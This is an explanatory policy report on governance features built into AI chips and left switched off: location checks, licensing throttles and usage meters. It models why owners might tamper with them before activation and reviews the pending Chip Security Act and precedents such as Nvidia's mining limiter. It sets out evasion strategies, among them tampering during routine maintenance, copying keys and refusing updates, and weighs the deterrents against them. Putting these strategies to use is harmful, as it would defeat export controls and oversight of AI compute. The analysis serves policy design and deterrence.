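# Tampering with dormant governance features in AI chips before they are activated

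## What are dormant chip governance features, and what can go wrong while they are switched off?

A dormant governance feature is circuitry or firmware in an AI chip that would let an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty body, verify or restrict what the owner does with the chip. It stays off until someone with the authority to activate it does so. Such features belong to a wider group of proposals, usually called "hardware-enabled mechanisms", for building some of the enforcement of AI rules into chips. Most writing on these mechanisms covers how they would work once they are running, and much less covers the years before activation, when the chips' owners may not want the feature to work and nobody has a routine reason to inspect it.

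### The hardware in brief

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, is a typical example. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that runs before and beneath the operating system. One-time-programmable fuses are tiny elements in the silicon that a manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset, so they are a good place to store a chip's identity and keys.

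A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. In secure boot, the chip checks the signature on its firmware at start-up and runs the firmware only if an approved party signed it. In remote attestation, the chip signs and sends a report of its identity and the firmware it is running, which a verifier can check from anywhere. As Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the report is only as trustworthy as the private key embedded in the chip, so it means little if someone has compromised that key.

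### What the features would do, and what "dormant" means for each

A governance feature can be "dormant" in three ways. Its code may not be on the chip yet, in which case the chip has only the ability to accept it later. The code may be installed but idle. Or the chip may contain dedicated circuitry that stays inactive until it receives a signed command. Writers on the subject seldom specify which they mean, but the distinction matters because the owner would have to tamper with something different in each case.

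Location verification is one governance feature that could be left dormant. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a protocol for it in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own private key, and the server times the round trip. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,500 kilometres, and several servers together can narrow the area further. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Chips like the H100 already hold a suitable key, so a dormant location check would mostly be code that is not yet installed, or that is installed but does not answer challenges.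 The key must stay secret while the check is dormant. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner who extracted the key could fake a chip's location. The fake replies would carry valid signatures once the check was activated.

Offline licensing goes further and restricts the chip. It has three parts: a licence, which is a signed file authorising a certain amount of computing; a meter, which counts that amount down; and a throttle, which slows or stops the chip when the count reaches zero. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, each licence names one chip, so it will not work on another, and carries a number higher than the last licence's, so it cannot be reused. One version from the research institute RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing performance. Offline licensing is the clearest candidate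 for dormant circuitry that a signed command would later activate. The meter and throttle would be in the silicon from the start, but the throttle would be fully open and the chip would run as though licensing did not exist. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggested a cheaper option, in which firmware updates could put early versions of a licence onto exported chips. The dormant feature would then again be code that has not yet been installed.

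Usage metering is already partly active. It is meant to produce a signed total of the work a chip has done, measured in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy. A regulator could compare this total with a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models. The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities, but engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance against a hostile owner because they are accessible through firmware. A dormant meter on such a chip would consist of counters that run all the time and signing and reporting code that is idle or absent.

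Workload reporting would tell a verifier what kind of work a chip is doing, such as whether it is training an AI model or simulating the weather, or whether a training run left out a prohibited dataset. In cooperative conditions, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their workloads. A government shipping chips today could hardly know what it will want reported in five years, so the dormant feature would be a protected area of the processor, closed even to the owner, and reserved for a reporting program that has not yet been written.

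Some features do not fit the scheme. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, with settings that the exporter could update. If the exporter set the limit so high that it never restricted anything, the feature would be dormant in effect, but its circuitry would still run the whole time. That may be better for a verifier than circuitry that does nothing.

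### Why ship a feature and leave it off

The main argument for installing governance features before they are needed is that developing and deploying them takes years. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need at least 18 months, and up to 4 years, of serious technical work to close the gaps in current chips, with most of that work going into resistance to tampering. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment, because new chips replace old ones slowly. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a programme that began in January 2027 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

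The time estimates are rough. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that replacing the chips at major data centres would take 3 to 5 years, or retrofitting them 2 to 4 years. It interprets the CNAS research as giving 4 to 8 years for developing fully tamper-proof hardware alone. Its total for the most secure version is 6 to 12 years from early 2026, but that period may not have started yet. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as ideas without working prototypes, although an early prototype of one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, was demonstrated in November 2024.

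Firmware for existing chips could be ready in months, but its security would be much weaker. A government that waits until it is sure it needs a more secure feature will probably get it too late. O'Gara and colleagues note that the stock of chips without any mechanism keeps growing in the meantime. They also think it is too early to know which uses of these mechanisms will be desirable, and they want technical work to give governments and developers options they can take up or leave. Shipping the features dormant keeps those options open without first settling the policy on their use. CNAS likewise wrote that the features "need not be used immediately".

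The lead time also causes some of the dormancy. If a government waits to activate the feature until most chips in service have it, and the rollout takes four years, the earliest chips will have spent four years in their owners' hands with the feature off, even though the government always intended to use it.

### Does any AI chip carry one today?

As of early December 2026, no AI chip is publicly known to carry a governance feature built in for later activation, though there are partial cases. Such a feature could still exist undisclosed, since a manufacturer could have reasons to keep quiet about it.

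Existing security features are the most common type. The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and remote attestation, and CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the functions that governance would need. But these features are already switched on, and they serve the customer's own security. Commercial versions typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware, as an owner does.

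Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that O'Gara and colleagues cite, is closer in form. Customers buy licences to unlock functions in their Intel chips, so the chips do contain circuitry that stays off until it receives a signed command. But the command switches on something the owner wants. An owner tempted to cheat would try to activate it early, whereas with a governance feature the owner would be tempted to prevent activation permanently.

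The closest thing to an actual activation involves software. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which its own blog presented as "opt-in". Nvidia made the tool generally available, free of charge, in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to run it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the tool checks the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. It uses server data and communication delays to do this. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*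 (2026) puts its coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs.

An optional check became compulsory for one group of customers in less than a year, while the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips, was still before Congress. The chips in this case had no dormant features beyond their ordinary security hardware, but the case shows that demand for a check can arise faster than the check can be built into silicon.

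### How the feature fails

During the years when nobody checks the feature, a chip's owner can disable it, remove it, or replace it with an imitation. The chip still trains models at full speed because the feature plays no part in that work, and no missing report alerts the government because none is due yet. The government finds out when it orders activation, which is presumably when it most needs the feature, and replacing the chips would then take years. It may not find out even then if a good imitation acknowledges the order and returns plausible reports without restricting anything.

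Ordinary faults can also disable a dormant feature without anyone noticing. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap units periodically, as O'Gara and colleagues note. A fault in the arithmetic circuits tends to show up in the chip's work, but a fault in an idle licensing circuit would stay hidden until activation. On a single chip, a verifier might then be unable to tell wear from sabotage. Across many chips, failures from wear should vary with age, heat and production batch, while failures from tampering should vary with ownership. To use that difference, a verifier would want to know the feature's normal failure rate. Nobody has measured that rate, and nobody is known to have shipped such a feature.

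Attacks after activation are a separate and better studied problem. With the system running, an owner might relay location challenges through faster connections, try to reuse a licence, or split a training run into pieces that look like something else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a chip's replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden location, the regulator can assume the chip is there. Before activation, the regulator has no replies to judge. The owner can also spend years trying to tamper with the feature, and loses a chip if an attempt fails, without necessarily alerting anyone.

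### Presence, connection, function and readiness

Calling a dormant feature intact involves four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, a chip might have a licence lock, a small block of circuitry that holds the regulator's public key and a meter. One control line runs from this block to a throttle on the arithmetic units. The throttle is open for now.

Presence means the block is still on the chip, along with its firmware and the right key. Connection means the control line still runs from the block to the throttle. If the line no longer reaches the throttle, the block can be present, and can even respond correctly to queries, without being able to control the throttle.

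To function correctly, the block should accept a genuine licence and reject a forged or used one. The meter should count down at the proper rate, and the block should signal the throttle when the allowance reaches zero. A block could pass a layout inspection and still do any of this wrong because of a fault or a change too small for the inspector to see.

Readiness covers every step from the order to its effect on the chips, and many of those steps happen outside the chip. The regulator must still have its signing key, and the staff and systems to issue licences for perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. The command has to reach data centres that keep their machines off the internet. The chips then have to slow down, and the verifier needs a way to confirm that they did. O'Gara and colleagues list the scale of licensing and the isolation of some data centres as open problems for features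 in normal use. A successful demonstration of readiness would establish the other three claims for the chips that took part. But readiness can fail even if every chip works properly, because the regulator may have lost its key or the institution meant to issue the licences may no longer exist.

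## Why would an owner tamper before activation, and what would deter it?

Tampering with a dormant feature is a kind of insurance. The owner pays for it now and benefits only if somebody later orders activation. Considered purely as a question of money, early tampering pays when

p × B > C + d × F

Here p is the chance of activation during the chip's working life, B is the value the owner keeps by escaping activation, C is the cost of tampering with each chip, d is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty per chip.

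### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities for a governance feature, so the figures below are assumptions. Suppose an owner puts the chance of activation at 20%, expects to keep $15,000 of value per chip by escaping it, and can tamper for $500 per chip. The expected gain before that cost is 20% of $15,000, or $3,000 per chip. If nobody can detect the tampering, the owner expects to net $2,500 per chip, or $25 million on 10,000 chips.

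With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to reach $50,000 per chip to cancel that $2,500. The figure rises to $250,000 at 1% and falls to $10,000 at 25%. In *The Chip Security Act*, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the location-check bill pending in Congress and cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. That is roughly $36,000–50,000 per chip. At 5% detection, confiscating the chip would therefore at most cancel this owner's gain, and it would deter less each year as the chip lost value.

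The cost of tampering per chip depends heavily on how many chips an owner has, because most of the expense may be the one-time cost of working out a method. If that research costs $5 million, it adds $500 per chip for an owner of 10,000 chips and $50 for an owner of 100,000. Breakage can make tampering unprofitable even without an inspection. If tampering ruins 7% of the chips and each is worth $36,000, the average loss is $2,520 per chip, which cancels the $2,500 gain.

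Owners differ even more in what they would gain by escaping activation. Under an activated licensing scheme, a cloud company doing lawful work might lose little, perhaps facing some paperwork and an occasional outage, while a smuggler could lose the use of the chip altogether. Deterring the smuggler would therefore take a much larger penalty than deterring the cloud company.

### Tampering now or waiting

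The formula compares early tampering with never tampering, but an owner can also wait and tamper only if the order comes. In the example, there is an 80% chance that the order never comes, in which case the owner has saved $500 per chip, broken nothing and kept the warranty. Waiting also lets the owner see what activation involves, and the owner may decide that it is tolerable.

If late tampering were certain to work and nobody could detect it, waiting would be worth 20% of $14,500, or $2,900 per chip, compared with $2,500 for tampering early. An owner who is confident that late tampering will work should therefore wait. Tampering early is the better choice if late tampering has less than about an 87% chance of success.

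An owner who waits for the activation order may not have time to tamper, because altering tens of thousands of chips takes time and the order might take effect within weeks. Before activation, the owner can alter the chips during routine maintenance and record any resulting failures as ordinary faults. Afterwards, inspectors may be on site, and a chip that stops reporting draws attention. Early tampering may also be legal if no law, export licence or contract protects the idle feature, since the owner may only be modifying their own property.

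An owner could also take a middle course by developing a tampering method early, testing it on a few chips, and keeping it ready. This may be the most attractive option. The owner would still pay for the research, but almost the whole fleet would stay intact, so an inspector who checked it before activation would find nothing wrong. A short interval between the activation order and its effect would help more than inspection, because the owner would have less time to use the method.

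### Why public debate could set off tampering

An owner's estimate of p depends on the news. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This resembles the offline licensing that a dormant throttle would enforce, so an owner who took the plan seriously would think activation more likely.

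Suppose such a debate raised the owner's estimate of the chance of activation from 20% to 40%. The expected gain from tampering would double to $6,000, and the penalty needed at 5% detection would rise from $50,000 to $110,000. A penalty set before the debate would then be too small just as activation became more likely. Debates also tend to produce an activation date, so owners who had been waiting would know how long they had left to tamper.

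The formula predicts this effect, but nobody has observed it. The debate could also have the opposite effect if it led to narrow conditions for activation, which would lower both p and B. Still, a government that expects a debate would be wise to outlaw tampering and inspect a baseline sample of chips before the debate starts.

### Owners with honest reasons

Some owners who do not intend to break any rule would still want the feature gone. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes much of their case. It argues that a control that can disable a GPU remotely is a single point of failure, and that building one in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia notes that its GPUs run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

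Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to obtain the keys, security researchers found serious flaws in the system, and users lost confidence in it. Nvidia also objects to control without the user's knowledge and consent, and warns that features allowing it would damage trust in American technology.

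The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a similar worry about the mechanisms the bill would mandate. Owners outside the United States have a further problem, because a foreign government would control the switch. A hospital or bank in another country might reasonably ask what would happen to its computing in a trade dispute.

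An owner who fears hackers has to consider the chance that anyone activates the feature, including a thief with a stolen key or an official who makes a mistake. Such an owner may want to remove a throttle even if the regulator has convincingly promised never to use it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers most of these points, but only for location checks. It says a timed signal can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. It also says the software cannot slow the chip or read its work, whereas the Clipper Chip was designed to let the government read private messages. The software needs no new hardware, according to the group, because it extends the remote attestation that Nvidia already sells. The group cites working prototypes on H100 chips and Nvidia's statement that location software is technically feasible. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Foster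 they could implement the bill's measures, though Foster said they never put this in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the measures "potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

The replies to Nvidia's objection seem right for location checks, but they do not apply to a dormant licensing throttle, which would slow the chip and would need new hardware. Whoever held the activation key could slow every chip that trusted it. Nvidia's objection is serious here, although it is weaker against a feature the manufacturer discloses than against a secret one. Dividing the key among several parties, so that no single thief or government could use it, would address part of the remaining concern. Some of Nvidia's examples are also less relevant than they seem, because the proposals concern data-centre chips and would not affect casino machines or game consoles.

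The Action Fund reassures owners that they would control the location software themselves, and quotes Nvidia's remark that software features under the user's control are not backdoors. But that control would also make it easier for a dishonest owner to disable the software.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most recent official text of the Chip Security Act is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 28 June 2026), which proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country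 Commerce names.

Besides location verification by timed signals, the permitted methods would include periodic on-site audits and periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives an owner time to move anything it wants to hide. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection does not require one. Random checks of a sample of chips would raise d, which predictable audits keep low.

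The duty to report tampering has weakened over time. The bill as introduced in May 2025, which the legislation database AGORA reproduces in *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required export-licence holders to report promptly any credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to, including attempts to disable or spoof its security mechanisms. The committee text of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, still obliged Commerce to put a reporting requirement in its final rule, but under Huizenga's June text the rule "may include" one.

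The text also requires a study of further measures, due two years after enactment and then annually for three years. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling them, including what each would cost and how easily someone could defeat it. It would also have to estimate the cost of tampering at scale, which is C in the formula. An official estimate would be very useful because nobody has published one for a governance feature. Commerce could then require the better mechanisms within another two years. If Congress enacts the bill in December 2026, that requirement could take until December 2030.

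The original study would also have covered ways to verify a chip's workload and to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took the latter topic to include kill switches. Neither topic is in the June text.

Under a separate clause, the section may not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also may not be read as mandating location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or as applying to chips in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it describes the bill as forbidding kill switches. The clause does not ban manufacturers from installing them, and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged.

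### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March (bill tracker wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July there was a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill that month, but the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense 2026, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*).

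On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good. But negotiators had not yet released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's.

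Of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Neither concerns chip features, but both could affect tampering indirectly if they make advanced chips scarcer in China. Each smuggled chip would then be worth more there, and its holder would have more to lose from activation.

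### Would the Act protect a feature that is still off?

Huizenga's wording probably would not require anyone to report tampering with a dormant licensing throttle. The optional reporting duty applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip, and evidence of tampering counts as one instance of that failure. A dormant licensing throttle does not confirm where a chip is, so disabling it would not cause such a failure. An owner could cut the throttle's control line, keep answering location checks honestly, and arguably trigger no duty to report.

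A broader reading is possible, since the definition of a chip security mechanism opens with any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism", which could include an idle one. Commerce could say so in its rule. The May 2025 text would have supported this reading better because it covered tampering with the product itself and with "other chip security mechanisms". A dormant location check fits this reading more easily than a throttle because it serves the Act's purpose. But if an owner met the requirement through audits, damage to an unused location check might still fall outside the duty.

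Even the broad reading leaves large gaps. The requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it would probably miss chips already installed there, and it exempts every chip in the United States. The text also does not directly prohibit an owner from tampering. If Congress or Commerce wanted to protect dormant features, the simplest fix would be to add a sentence that names them and forbids anyone to alter them, whether or not they are switched on.

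The penalties might be large enough to deter tampering. A breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which as enacted allowed civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Twice the value of a $36,000 chip is $72,000, which is above the $50,000 needed in the example at 5% detection but well short of the $250,000 needed at 1%. If one transaction covered thousands of chips, deterrence would therefore depend on detecting more of the tampering.

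### Licences, supply and rewards

Export licences could close part of the legal gap without waiting for Congress. Commerce could require buyers, as a condition of the licence, to leave the dormant feature intact, report damage to it and admit inspectors. Tampering before activation would then breach the licence. However, such conditions cover only exports that need a licence, and they are hard to enforce against a later owner who never signed anything. Huizenga's text would have Commerce recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that carry security mechanisms. Owners who stood to lose that easier access to chips by tampering would also have a reason to keep the feature working.

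Manufacturers could also deter tampering. A warranty could exclude any chip whose governance feature the owner has altered, which would make tampering more expensive while the warranty lasted. The threat of losing access to future chips is probably stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Martin notes that Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. Losing its supplier could cost a company more than any fine if it needs each new generation of chips to stay in business. This threat would not work on smugglers who buy through intermediaries, because they have no such relationship with the manufacturer.

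Whistleblower rewards might be the most cost-effective deterrent, because tampering at scale is hard to do alone. Suppose 20 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, which cuts the penalty needed in the example from $50,000 to less than $14,000 per chip. One report can also expose a whole fleet, whereas an inspector may find altered chips one at a time. On 10,000 chips, fines at that level would total almost $140 million, so a 10% reward would pay the whistleblower nearly $14 million. Rewards would work less well where the owner is a state, or where employees could not safely report to a foreign regulator.

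All of these measures raise the cost of being caught. A government could also reduce what the owner gains by tampering. If activation were narrow enough that escaping it was worth only $2,500 per chip, the expected gain at a 20% chance of activation would be $500. That equals the cost of tampering, so the owner would not profit even with no risk of detection. Clear legal limits on who may activate the feature, and compensation for mistaken shutdowns, would help reduce the gain. They would also address some of the honest owners' objections, which fines do not.

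## How can a dormant feature be lost, and has this happened to other built-in restrictions?

A dormant feature can fail in three ways. Someone can remove it, disable it so that it is still on the chip but no longer works, or spoof it with an imitation that gives the replies the real feature would give. What an inspector could notice before activation depends on which part has failed.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) lists the weak points of an offline licensing design for existing chips such as the H100. Most of these weak points also apply to other governance features. The table extends the list and shows which claims would no longer hold after each loss: presence, connection, function or readiness.

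| Part affected | What goes wrong | Result | Claim that fails | Visible change while the feature is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The chip runs a version with altered governance code or none | Removal, or spoofing if the new version imitates the old | Presence or function | Perhaps the version number, if somebody asks for it |
| Configuration settings | A limit or switch has the wrong value, or no longer responds to changes | Disabling | Function | At most the stored value |
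| Keys and identity | Another machine has the chip's private key, or many chips share one identity | Spoofing | Readiness, and function if the chip accepts another chip's licence | None |
| Enforcing circuitry | The licence lock, the throttle or the line between them no longer works | Disabling or removal | Connection or presence | Perhaps physical marks on the chip |
| Usage meter | The count is too low | Disabling or spoofing | Function | None if the meter is idle; perhaps a mismatch with electricity records if it is running |
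| Activation channel | The order cannot reach the chip, or nobody can sign a valid one | Disabling | Readiness | None until somebody sends a test order |

Copied keys may be the hardest loss to notice. If someone copies a chip's private key, another machine can impersonate the chip, which could itself be undamaged and pass an inspection. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025), Petrie says that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip's silicon, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Mulligan adds that the need for highly specialised tools might not deter a motivated owner.

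The regulator and the manufacturer hold other important keys off the chip. Anyone with the regulator's private key could issue valid licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's could sign altered firmware that every chip of that model would accept as genuine. Inspecting the chips would not reveal that either key had been stolen or leaked. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the draft Chip Security Act did not specify what enforcement would follow if owners spoofed the signals from their chips.

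An exporter could keep a limit on linked chips dormant by setting it very high. An owner who tampered with the limit would want the same value, so the stored number would look right. The verifier would not learn that the chip no longer obeyed until they tried to lower the limit.

The owner may not need to alter the chip to get around a dormant licensing feature. If a regulator keeps licensing effectively dormant by automatically issuing generous licences, the owner can save unused ones and keep running the chip for a while after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

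### Why scale matters

Petrie considers it most important to stop attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting licence checks in many places on a chip. It similarly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, even by a state that physically possesses them.

Owners can remove a dormant feature from many chips most easily through firmware, because chips of the same model usually run the same code. An owner who finds a flaw in that code can use the same method on every chip, probably with the tools that install ordinary updates. An owner who alters the circuitry has to work on each chip separately. If that took ten hours per chip, 10,000 chips would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people.

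A firmware flaw is also easier to repair, since the manufacturer can fix the whole fleet with one update. But the update helps only on chips that install it. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips they have not updated since. An owner who wants to keep the flaw has a reason to refuse updates.

The worst place for a flaw is the boot ROM, the start-up code that the manufacturer builds permanently into the silicon. It runs first and checks the software that loads next. A flaw there can affect every chip of that design, and no software update can correct the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible need to replace insecure chips among the main disadvantages of relying on their built-in security features.

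An owner could defeat some features by altering only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a small number of compromised devices could pass training results between clusters that a size limit was supposed to keep separate.

### Losing the feature by accident

An owner can also lose the feature unintentionally, most simply by missing an update. If the manufacturer plans to send the feature's code later, a chip that never receives the code won't have the feature. Operators may have good reason to postpone updates, since a faulty one could interrupt work on thousands of chips. Petrie suggests that governments require the update where they can, and otherwise tie it to export approvals and warranties. An updated chip may still accept its old firmware, so a verifier also has to check that rollback protection now blocks the old version.

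Repairs can undo the feature too. A technician who replaces a faulty board might fit one with older firmware or different settings. Replacing hardware is especially difficult when limits tie a chip to a fixed group, because the replacement does not belong to the group. O'Gara and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can securely update the permitted group when hardware breaks.

A refurbisher might restore factory settings that date from before the feature existed. After a resale, the chip may be intact while the regulator's records still show the previous owner. The activation order would then go to a company that no longer has the chip.

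Cryptographic methods can also become obsolete, and Ansari notes that when the method is built into hardware, somebody has to replace the hardware. In a four-year rollout, the signature method in the earliest chips would have to last four years before anyone used it, and then for the rest of the chips' working lives. The regulator's key could also expire, and a chip with no way to accept a new one might reject a genuine order.

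Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. If routine updates used up that space during dormancy, the chip could reach activation with little room left.

Manufacturers eventually stop supporting old products. On its *Product Security* page, Nintendo promised security updates for its Switch console until at least 29 April 2026, about nine years after it went on sale. Once support ends, flaws discovered later may stay unfixed for as long as owners keep using the hardware. A regulator would want the manufacturer to support the feature for as long as the chips are in use, and would need a plan in case the manufacturer went out of business.

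### Nvidia's mining limiter

Manufacturers have sold other restricted hardware to people who wanted the restrictions gone. The closest precedent for a licensing throttle is probably the limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021 to make its gaming cards less attractive for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060 would launch on 25 February with its mining speed cut by about half. The limiter relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.

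The first version of the limiter lasted less than a month. In March, Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver with part of the limiter missing. The cards accepted it because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Smith (2021) judged in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that nobody could stop people from passing it on. Some of the limiter's checks still worked, so the card ran at full mining speed only in some configurations.

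Nvidia fixed the problem only on new cards. RTX 3060s that shipped from mid-May would not work with the faulty driver, but cards already sold were unchanged. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that Nvidia would not label the two kinds differently, so an inspector could not have told from the model name which cards still had a fully working limiter. From late May, Nvidia also put the limiter on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, with a label, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

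The second version lasted longer. In August 2021 the mining company NiceHash announced a way to reach 70% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the company's announcement of a full unlock for most of the affected cards to 7 May 2022. In a test reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the unlock raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 77 million to about 108–110 million mining calculations per second.

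Two newer models had a third version of the limiter, which still worked after that announcement. NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed later the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). Both models had come out that year, so the third version lasted less than five months.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the mining limiter on its RTX 30-series cards the next month. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the driver's release notes did not mention the change. Owners noticed because their cards sped up. In PC Gamer's test, reported in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), one card mined a related currency more than a third faster with the new driver.

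Smith estimated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could earn around $5 a day in profit. Profits of that size were enough to keep people trying to bypass it for over a year. The owner of an AI chip could gain much more from bypassing a restriction.

The limiter's task was in one respect harder than a licensing throttle's would be, because it had to recognise mining among everything else a graphics card does. A licensing system can count clock cycles whatever the work is, so Petrie expects its firmware to be simpler. Workload reporting is more like the limiter, because it also has to tell one kind of work from another.

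### Phones and consoles

Secure boot on phones and consoles has often held for years, but the failures have usually been permanent for devices already sold.

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017, and its block on unauthorized code lasted about 13 months. In April 2018 researchers published a boot ROM flaw in its Nvidia chip. The flaw let owners run their own code and in theory affected other products with the same chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018). By July some newly made consoles reportedly had a fix (Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018)). TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of consoles still exposed at nearly 20 million. Nintendo could still ban consoles that ran pirated games from playing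 online.

The restrictions built into Apple's iPhones lasted longer. In September 2019 a researcher published a boot ROM flaw in every model from the iPhone 4S (2011) to the iPhone X. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to phones with the newer A12 chip or later. In June 2026 a security firm published another permanent flaw, this time in the A12 and its successor, the A13, as MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported. A12 phones first went on sale in September 2018, so the flaw had gone unpublished for almost eight years in phones recommended as replacements.

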